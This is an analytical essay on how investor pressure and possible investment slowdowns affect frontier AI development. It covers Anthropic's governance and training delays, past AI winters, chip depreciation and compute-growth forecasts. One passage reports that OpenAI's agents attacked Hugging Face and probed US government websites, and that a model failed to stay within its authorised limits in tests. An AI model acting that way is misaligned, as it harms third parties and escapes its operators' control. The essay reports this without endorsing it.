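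In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Anthropic raised about $30 billion in the same quarter, but the timing is weak evidence that investors wanted the change, because the company was raising money for much of 2025 and 2026. The new condition is about competitors, and Gan's model shows why a developer might adopt it even if shareholders didn't ask for it. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals and removes only part of the danger.

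Anthropic later told prospective shareholders that its position depends on speed. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to Cyprus Mail, Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that capabilities might advance faster than it could develop safety measures. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu of the Wharton School, who said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while acknowledging this danger. Anyone who bought shares after reading the prospectus had reason to expect rapid development, even if they never asked for it.

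### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's listing gave the public a share of its profits but little control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but at most 49.9% of the total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total, from a single share |
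| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They choose four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

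Under Anthropic's dual-class share structure, outside shareholders can't vote out the board for delaying a model. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The structure also makes an unwanted takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

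*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) cites two people familiar with the plans, who said the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders. But this doesn't show that the founders wanted the freedom to go slowly. Almost half of the technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, and founders usually want to keep control whatever their plans.

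The founders' position is stronger than the trust's. All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could act together against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model. But the founders' special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

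Founders and employees have their own reasons to care about the share price. NPR estimates that each Anthropic founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion and that the company's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each. A 10% fall in the share price would cost employees about $23 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which should weaken their personal motive, although a higher price would mean more money for the causes they support.

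Lenders and suppliers can put pressure on Anthropic even without votes. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that many of the company's computing costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. The pressure comes mainly from the need to keep sales growing as bills rise, since Anthropic could delay a new model and still sell its existing ones.

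In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. Anthropic has not been public long enough to tell.

### Delays in 2026

Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the decision as part of a wider case for slowing AI development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the stated reasons, which were to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (its trained parameters) from theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

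Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the news about its training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is evidence against the idea that shareholders always punish caution, but it doesn't show that they welcomed the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its stock indexes. Anthropic's October prospectus had also disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month, so investors already knew part of the news.

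Tech Trenches also notes that outsiders can't check the original training date. Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading. A company under pressure from investors might act this way, delaying work that would bring in revenue later while protecting current sales, but so might a company without that pressure if the finished models had passed its tests.

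A six-week delay is also a larger concession than it would have been in 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI helping with the work, so it isn't necessarily a sign that the record investment of 2026 made managers hurry.

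An earlier delay probably hurt Anthropic more. The company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay did not stop investors from putting $65 billion into the company in May, while the model was still held back. They may have seen the delay as temporary, or invested partly because they knew Anthropic had such a strong model.

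Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

OpenAI's delays followed more serious problems. In July 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, it paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported.

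According to Reuters, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. A day later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. If OpenAI's first priority had been to impress investors, it would have had good reason to release the model.

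Still, these pauses don't show that OpenAI was free from investor pressure. Another attack could have brought lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers, so investors may have preferred a delay too. OpenAI later lowered the valuation it was seeking. The shelved model may have contributed, but investors were also marking down Anthropic in October, which suggests the wider market mattered.

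OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that a stock-market listing would be "ill-advised" (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). A private company does not have to report to public shareholders every quarter, but Altman could also have been waiting for a better price.

Both developers could afford to wait because investors had already given them so much money. A developer with only a few months of cash would find it much harder to postpone a model that its next investors were waiting to see.

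## What did earlier investment collapses do to the technologies they had funded?

Governments and companies have twice cut their spending on AI after high hopes, first in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s. People in the field call these downturns AI winters. Investors in telephone and internet networks pulled out even faster between 2000 and 2002.

### Britain after the Lighthill report

In the 1960s the University of Edinburgh was one of the few places in the world with a large AI group, mostly thanks to a grant from Britain's Science Research Council. By the early 1970s the council was worried that British AI research wasn't delivering what researchers had promised, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). It asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to review the research. Edinburgh was also pressing for a DEC-10, the computer most American AI researchers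 used, according to an overview of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973).

Lighthill supported research on industrial automation and on computer models of the brain, but he attacked the work meant to connect them, especially robotics. He argued that in programs that prove mathematical theorems, the number of possibilities grows too quickly for faster computers to help. If each step of a proof offers ten choices, a computer a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further. More money for computers would therefore have bought little progress with those methods. Returns also diminish under today's scaling laws, but much more slowly.

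Disappointing results were only part of the reason for the review. Howe (2007), who led one of the research groups at the time, blames quarrels among the university's senior AI researchers, which had come to the council's attention, in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that the council wanted grounds to stop funding Donald Michie's Edinburgh laboratory. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems.

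*A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) reports that Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, one of its founders, had left for Sussex. But the remaining researchers kept producing important work. Between 1973 and 1976, one team built Freddy II, a robot that assembled wooden toys from a heap of parts. David Warren and others made the programming language Prolog practical. Geoffrey Hinton, whose later research helped create modern neural networks, finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1977 under Longuet-Higgins.

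Edinburgh's Prolog strongly influenced the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government programme to build advanced computers. Britain responded in 1983 with its own programme, Alvey, and Edinburgh's AI department grew from four academic staff to 15. Research that survived the cuts had indirectly helped to restore funding ten years later.

### American funding in the 1970s

The United States had no comparable collapse. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moved money out of robotics after the Lighthill report and a similar American review. This hurt SRI, a California institute that had specialised in robots. DARPA's funding for AI at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, though it came with more demands for practical results. The Lighthill report wasn't the only cause, since Congress had already restricted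 military research in 1969.

Membership of the main American association for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to Communications of the ACM. Membership is a better measure of interest in a field than of its progress, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a general AI winter in those years.

One of DARPA's cuts didn't clearly follow a technical failure. In 1971 the agency began spending $3 million a year on programs that could understand speech, with a target vocabulary of 1,000 words. Five years later a Carnegie Mellon program called HARPY at least came close to the goals and may have exceeded them. But DARPA and the researchers hadn't agreed in advance on how to test it. Some DARPA managers decided that the research effort had failed, and the agency cancelled a planned five-year extension.

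DARPA didn't fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984. IBM and other companies continued the research in the meantime. James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach to speech at Carnegie Mellon, moved to IBM in 1975 and founded Dragon Systems in 1982. They released a dictation program for continuous speech in 1997.

The cut may have delayed that product, but slow computers probably delayed it more. At IBM, the Bakers' program had needed about an hour to decode one sentence. The Bakers began building their commercial version only after they saw, in 1993, that desktop computers would soon be fast enough.

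### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The boom of the 1980s came from expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites estimates that companies and other investors put roughly $1 billion into them in 1985. Several firms also sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. In 1983 DARPA announced a ten-year, $1 billion programme called Strategic Computing, which attracted further private investment.

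Expert systems could save money, but they were expensive to maintain. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker, claimed savings of over $40 million a year from two systems that helped it fill orders. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Few customers could afford that. They had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but had to hire new experts to maintain it.

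Lisp machines failed for a different reason. Sun and other companies sold ordinary workstations to a much larger market, and those workstations improved so quickly that nobody needed a costly machine just for AI. Senator notes that none of the four best-known expert-system companies exists today.

*AI winter*, an archived encyclopaedia article, dates the downturn to 1987–93, but the National Research Council's figures show that federal spending on AI research rose from $257 million in 1987 to $274 million in 1988. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million to $36 million, and the agency had abandoned its project to build a self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987. The products had disappointed their buyers before the government withdrew most of its funding, so the funding cuts can't have caused the original failure.

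It is harder to tell whether the cuts then slowed other kinds of AI. The boom had given little support to neural networks, the technology behind today's models. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences. Neural-network researchers therefore had less to lose than their colleagues when expert systems failed, and they carried on under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* adds that the cheap computers that displaced expert systems later gave these researchers enough power to train larger networks.

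Expert systems survived too, mostly as parts of other software, such as the rule-based processing Oracle added to its databases. By the late 1990s, companies were using more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems, and the North American market was worth about $250 million a year. DARPA-funded work at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

### The telecommunications collapse

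The telecommunications boom left behind far more equipment. After Congress opened American telephone markets to more competition in 1996, new carriers borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many investors believed a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply it almost 2,000 times in three years. It was actually doubling about once a year, or growing about eightfold over the same period.

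Better equipment made the surplus worse. A fibre's capacity depends on how many colours of light it carries and how much data travels on each:

capacity = number of colours × data rate per colour

An optical fibre carrying 80 colours of light at 10 gigabits a second each has 320 times the capacity of the same fibre carrying one colour at 2.5 gigabits a second. Carriers were laying new cable while engineers were increasing the capacity of existing cable. By common estimates, only a few percent of the long-distance fibre in the United States was in use at the end of the boom.

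Equipment makers had lent customers money to buy their products, much as Nvidia and other suppliers now support AI developers. Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young carrier. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Lucent lost the loan and the customer, and another company bought most of Winstar's business for about $40 million.

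American telecom carriers' capital spending fell from roughly $120 billion in 2000 to under $60 billion in 2003. Global Crossing, which had built an international fibre network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The bankruptcy wiped out most of the debt but left the cables intact. Because the new owners had paid so little for the network, they could charge much lower prices and still make a profit.

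Prices for capacity on the busiest routes, such as those across the Atlantic, fell by more than 90% within a few years. Traffic kept roughly doubling each year through the crash, and companies offering video and other online services later used the cheap capacity. Jobs were slower to recover. Lucent, the owner of Bell Labs, shrank from more than 100,000 employees to about 35,000, partly by spinning off divisions.

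The two recoveries probably differed largely because the carriers' customers had wanted the internet all along, whereas many buyers of expert systems had stopped wanting the product. But two cases are too few to test this explanation, and we can't know how quickly either technology would have advanced without its crash. The choice of cases may also make collapses look less harmful than they are, since AI and the internet are famous today partly because they recovered, and a technology that lost its funding and never recovered would be easy to overlook.

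### How long do AI chips keep their value?

Fibre in the ground can last for decades, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years. If the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.49 each year, a dollar will buy 3.3 times as much after three years. A three-year-old chip would then be worth about 30% of its original price, even if it still worked perfectly, and a six-year-old chip about 9%.

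Companies disagree about how quickly to write off their chips. Alphabet spreads the cost of most servers over six years. Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. On $34 billion of chips, roughly the debt behind the chips in one gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity, the annual cost is:

- $5.7 billion over six years
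- $6.8 billion over five years
- $11.3 billion over three years

The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that long write-off periods make no sense when Nvidia replaces its products every two or three years. Rental prices so far offer little support for his argument. The H100 went on sale in 2022, yet it cost about as much to rent in spring 2026 as in mid-2024. Chips released before 2020 did become cheaper to rent. But these prices reflect a severe shortage of new chips, whereas in a bust, old chips would compete with idle new ones.

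Even in a collapse, owners would probably keep most of their AI chips running. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent (H100e). At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 9 cents an hour, while the rent in March 2026 was $2.35 an hour. If repairs, staff and other running costs tripled the 9 cents to 27 cents, rents could still fall by almost 90% before switching the chips off made sense. A collapse could therefore make computing very cheap for a few years, as the telecommunications crash did for bandwidth.

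If AI investment collapsed, the cheap computing capacity it left behind would not last as long as cheap fibre did. Carriers could upgrade an old cable by replacing the equipment at each end, but data-centre owners can't upgrade a chip that way. Better algorithms partly make up for this by letting old chips do more useful work, though a chip with too little memory for the newest models would gain less.

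Cheaper general-purpose computers made Lisp machines worthless. Today's AI chips are less exposed to that risk because they can run many kinds of model and do some scientific computing. Another difference, Senator points out, is that research laboratories bought most of the small number of Lisp machines, while some of the world's richest companies now make and use AI hardware. Those companies could still use their chips for advertising or search if demand for chatbots fell.

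### Buildings, knowledge and people

Data-centre buildings and grid connections are closer to fibre, since they can outlast several generations of chips. Suppose a gigawatt of capacity costs $34 billion for chips and $10.6 billion for buildings, the approximate amounts borrowed for Anthropic's programme. With straight-line write-offs over six years for chips and 20 years for buildings:

| Years after opening | Chips | Buildings | Share of original cost left |
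|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $34 billion | $10.6 billion | 100% |
| 3 | $17 billion | $9.0 billion | 58% |
| 6 | $0 | $7.4 billion | 17% |

A buyer who got the site cheaply after six years would still have to pay for new chips, and perhaps new cooling, so reusing the building would save at most about a quarter of the cost of starting again. It could also save the one or two years it takes to build a data centre, or more where new grid connections are scarce. That advantage depends on the building outlasting the crash.

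Technical knowledge survived both AI winters better than equipment did, but it depended on the people who had it. The Bakers took their methods from a university to IBM and then to their own company. A trained AI model is easier to preserve than an expert system, because anyone with a copy of its parameters can run it without the kind of staff DEC needed to maintain its expert system's rules. Developers such as DeepSeek have published models that would remain available if the developers failed. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models and many of their training methods secret, so what happened to that knowledge after a bankruptcy would depend on who bought the company and where its researchers went.

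## What would happen to AI progress if investment slowed now?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes how an investment slowdown could start. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars with uncertain returns, while many businesses struggle to put AI to use. If the revenue doesn't arrive, companies may sharply cut their spending on larger models. Training compute would then grow much more slowly than fivefold a year, and further progress would depend more on better algorithms.

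The same report includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In one, AI capabilities barely change after 2025, and a large drop in investment is one possible cause. In another, progress continues more slowly, partly because investors see lower returns. The other two involve rapid progress. The OECD considers all four plausible, but it does not estimate how much a given cut in spending would slow progress.

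### Slower growth, flat spending and a fall

A "slowdown" in investment can mean that spending grows more slowly, stays flat or falls. Total compute would keep growing in all three cases unless spending almost stopped, because new chips add to the ones already in use.

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, Epoch AI estimates. The total had tripled in a year, so they sold about 13.3 million H100e in 2025 alone. If owners retire no chips, the total grows each year by this factor:

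growth = 1 + (last year's additions ÷ existing stock) × change in spending × gain in price-performance

With flat spending and price-performance improving by a factor of 1.49, the first year gives:

1 + (13.3 ÷ 20) × 1 × 1.49 ≈ 2.0

The same spending buys 19.9 million H100e in the first year and 29.6 million in the second, so the stock doubles in the first year and grows 1.7-fold in the second. If spending stayed flat for many years, growth would approach 1.49-fold a year.

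The table applies the formula to other spending paths. The 70% is Epoch AI's figure for the recent yearly growth of hyperscalers' capex. The path of 25% and then 6% is the bank UBS's forecast for 2027 and 2028.

| Spending on chips | Stock after one year | Growth in first year | Stock after two years | Growth in second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 70% a year | 54 million | 2.7-fold | 139 million | 2.6-fold |
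| Grows 25%, then 6% | 45 million | 2.2-fold | 84 million | 1.9-fold |
| Stays flat | 40 million | 2.0-fold | 69 million | 1.7-fold |
| Halves, then stays flat | 30 million | 1.5-fold | 45 million | 1.5-fold |
| Stops | 20 million | None | 20 million | None |

Even if spending halved, as it did among American telephone carriers between 2000 and 2003, the world's AI compute would still grow by about 50% a year. Excluding retired chips from the total makes little difference at first, because two-thirds of the stock was less than a year old.

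Starting the example a year later hardly changes the result. If chip makers sold 2.5 times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025, the stock would be about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026. If spending then stayed flat, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold in 2028.

The result is more sensitive to price-performance. If price-performance improved at Epoch AI's longer-run rate of about 1.3-fold a year, growth under flat spending would fall to 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second. A 15% rise in server prices, like the one Nvidia reportedly told large customers to expect, would by itself reduce a 1.49-fold gain in price-performance to about 1.3-fold.

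Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) gives a much bleaker estimate. He calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, while their cost grew 2.35-fold. If that cost stopped rising, he argues, computing power would grow only about 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase he expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take 22 years.

Nesov gets slower growth because he considers a single training system built from new chips on a fixed budget, so last year's chips don't make this year's system any larger. However, a developer can use its older chips to run experiments and serve customers, and put more of its new ones into training. The stock example therefore describes a developer's total compute better, while Nesov's figure describes the largest training run the developer can afford if it never changes how it divides its budget.

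### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in compute would affect the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. They start by assuming that the time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, and A measures how good the algorithms are. F can be any smooth function. Growth in the time horizon then comes from growth in either one:

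growth of Y = η × (growth of C + growth of A)

Growth here means logarithmic growth, so a fourfold rise counts as twice as much growth as a twofold rise. The term η is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms would make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

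They then need to explain where better algorithms come from. They use a standard economic model of research in which experimental compute, E, is the only input:

growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

More experiments speed up progress, to a degree set by λ. Better algorithms make the next improvement harder to find, to a degree set by β. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, progress settles at a pace where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

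growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

In the last step, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute. Both then grow at the same rate as the total:

growth of Y = η × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the ratio between their growth rates was roughly constant too. If that ratio holds, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons. A horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14.

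This effect is much stronger than growth accounting suggests, because in this model a shortage of compute also slows algorithmic progress. In growth accounting, algorithms keep improving as before, so slower compute growth removes only compute's own share of progress.

The two historical trends can't show that compute caused the longer horizons, because anything else that grew steadily over those years, such as the number of AI researchers, would match the growth in horizons equally well. The causal claim depends on the assumptions about how research works.

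### The test on Llama and Qwen

The theory implies that if η is constant, a graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales for models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this using two such groups, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with models of several sizes.

They inferred most of the models' time horizons from scores on other tests, which gave them 30 data points. They then fitted one slope to all the points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and test. Compute explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for those levels.

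The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla law to calculate how much compute an efficiently trained model would have needed to reach the same loss. This adjustment raised the R² to 0.949.

The fit is good, but the two families cover only a small part of what developers do to improve models, and neither shows what happens when a developer has fewer chips for research. The test supports the first half of the theory, which links compute to time horizons, but does not cover the second half, which links experiments to better algorithms.

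### What the model forecasts

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's future compute from spending projections the company had made by September 2025, assuming that the computing power a dollar buys would keep increasing at its past rate. Under these projections, OpenAI's compute stays close to its historical trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

On this path, a model first completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute stays on trend. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

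A compute slowdown that starts in 2028 would have little effect on milestones due that year but would greatly delay harder ones that are still several doublings away. Going from eight-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, requires 4.4 doublings of the time horizon. That takes 2.6 years if the horizon doubles every seven months and 5.1 years if it doubles every 14.

The flattening at the top of the graph could make the delays much longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let the benefit of compute decline as models grow, the delay in reaching week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. This version fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, but it has an extra parameter and depends heavily on a few large models.

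### How the model has held up

Time horizons have since grown faster than the trend behind these forecasts. One of the measure's developers, writing for METR (2026), estimated that they grew about sixfold in nine months. A seven-month doubling time would have given a 2.4-fold increase. He also warned that people often overstate how precise the measurements are.

Faster growth in compute can't easily explain the difference. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, so the multiplier in the model seems to have changed. A contributor to the online discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that developers were rapidly raising the compute they used for reinforcement learning until it approached the amount used for pre-training. If so, the faster growth in horizons would end once the two amounts were similar, leaving horizons less than a year ahead of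 the old trend.

OpenAI's plans have changed too. The headline of the 2025 article that supplied its projections referred to a "$350 billion computing cost problem". By December 2026, OpenAI had about $750 billion in computing commitments through the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The two figures may cover different years and kinds of cost, but a slowdown on the path OpenAI planned in 2025 now looks less likely. The 2033 and 2029 dates are therefore outdated, though the method for comparing two compute paths could still be useful.

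A more basic objection is that the model leaves out research labour. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out progress driven mainly by AI systems doing research. They also tried a version that includes human researchers, based on evidence that OpenAI's staff had grown 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Human hiring therefore changes the result only slightly, but a large workforce of AI researchers could change it much more, depending on how well labour can replace experiments.

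The table below compares the model with growth accounting. It starts from fivefold yearly growth in training compute and threefold algorithmic progress, and shows how much of the present pace would remain if compute grew more slowly.

| Yearly growth in compute | Algorithms keep improving threefold | Algorithms slow in proportion to compute |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold, as in the first year of flat spending | 66% | 43% |
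| 1.49-fold, as after many years of flat spending | 55% | 25% |
| None | 41% | 0% |

Recent growth has been sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling every 3.5 months. If spending stayed flat, the doubling time would lengthen to between five and eight months in the first year, and to between six and 14 months after many years. The long-term doubling time up to 2025 was seven months, so AI might still improve about as quickly as it did for most of that period. These estimates assume the recent acceleration lasts, which it may not.

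### If compute stopped growing altogether

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model allows labour to replace some compute. It uses an estimate, based on interviews and surveys, that ten times as much experimental compute would raise research output about 2.5 times. Losing nine-tenths of that compute would therefore cut algorithmic progress to about 40% of its former pace. If the same relationship holds for smaller changes, losing half would cut the pace by about a quarter.

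The paper also models a complete stop in the growth of training and experimental compute at the start of 2027. With one author's settings, the date when AI could take over a developer's coding moves from 2030 to 2039. The remaining work takes twelve years instead of three, so progress is about a quarter as fast. The table above lists 41% and zero for the same case.

A later stop would delay progress much less. If compute stops growing in 2029 instead, the same milestone slips only to March 2031, because developers would by then have most of the compute they need. A stop in growth also takes time to have its full effect, because developers keep their old chips and lose only the additional experiments they would otherwise have run.

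These dates depend heavily on the model's parameters. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures model has 33 of them. Changing the one that sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The fourfold slowdown is more informative than the year 2039, but it comes from the same parameters.

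A commenter on Nesov's post expected a similar lag. He guessed, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped at once, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its previous rate. He reasoned partly that companies growing at full speed use their staff and chips inefficiently, and would learn to use them better once growth stopped.

### What would soften a slowdown

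Lower chip prices could make up for part of the lost spending. Nvidia's gross margin is high enough that it could cut prices substantially and still cover production costs. The same commenter estimated that losing most of that margin would make a data centre 30–60% cheaper, depending on how much of its cost is chips. A fixed budget would then buy 1.4 to 2.5 times as much compute. If total spending halved at the same time, buyers would still add 71–125% as much compute as they would have before.

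This gain would come only once and would equal about one to two years of ordinary improvement in price-performance. Nvidia pays for the development of its next chips out of these margins, so a price war could slow later improvements. Nvidia also has no reason to lower prices much while buyers are competing for its chips.

Developers could also rent chips that others no longer want. If weaker start-ups closed or cloud customers cut back, OpenAI and Anthropic could expand their computing capacity faster than the total stock of chips grew, much as Anthropic did when it rented xAI's first data centre.

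A developer could move compute from customers to research. Judging by how Anthropic divided its compute in the first half of 2026, moving all of its paying customers' share to research would raise research compute by about 41%. But Anthropic would lose the revenue that pays for the chips, so it could do this only briefly.

An investment slump could slow research even at a developer whose total compute was still growing. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) argues that slower development would let Anthropic concentrate on earning money from its existing models. If Anthropic doubled the compute for paying customers by taking it from research, research compute would fall by 41%.

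Existing contracts would delay the effect of any cut, since developers such as Anthropic buy capacity a year or more in advance. Chips that have been sold but not yet installed would delay it further. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million were running. If sales had stopped then, operating compute would still have grown by 25–67% as owners installed the rest.

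Cash also provides some protection. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026. Világgazdaság, citing The Information, reports that the company could spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year. The shortfall is about 80% larger than earlier forecasts, but at that rate the money would last almost three years.

OpenAI's commitments are much larger than that reserve. Paying the $750 billion evenly from 2027 to 2030 would cost about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its annualised revenue in November. OpenAI could get through a bad year on its cash, but it couldn't pay for its planned expansion without much higher sales or new investors.

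### What would make it worse

AI-related borrowers issued more than $500 billion of debt in 2026, according to Világgazdaság. Hyperscalers, which build data centres, issued $279 billion of it, more than two and a half times what they issued in 2025.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that supplies OpenAI, owed about $47 billion at the end of September, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), a report published on a German investor site. The extra return investors demand for the risk of lending to CoreWeave rose by 5.57 percentage points in three months. If the company had to refinance all its debt at rates that much higher, it would pay another $2.6 billion a year in interest.

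By 25 November, CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 yielded almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. A company that must pay close to that rate on new loans will struggle to build more data centres. Developers with signed contracts might then wait for capacity that their suppliers can't afford to finish building.

Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion, and it will still owe its lenders if OpenAI can't pay. Oracle's risk premium rose by 1.78 percentage points over the same three months, which suggests that lenders see the danger but think it far smaller than CoreWeave's.

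Weak sales could start this process. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Hindustan Times. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, which implies a target of about $62 billion. People familiar with the matter blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*).

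OpenAI has little room for slow sales. In the September quarter, its revenue was about $10 billion, and Microsoft, one of its suppliers, took in about the same amount from it. That was some 11% of Microsoft's total revenue.

If a weaker model reduces sales, investors may provide less money for the compute that would improve the next model. But a single disappointing release would not necessarily start a lasting decline. Customers had responded well to GPT-6 only two months earlier, and some of the revenue OpenAI loses may go to Anthropic or Google, which would spend it on their own compute.

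### Market unease in late 2026

Some investors had expected slower spending growth for months. Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* summarises a Reuters analysis from July, which included UBS's forecast that capex growth would slow to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. At those rates, capex would still rise from the roughly $730 billion in guidance for 2026 to about $910 billion in 2027 and $970 billion in 2028.

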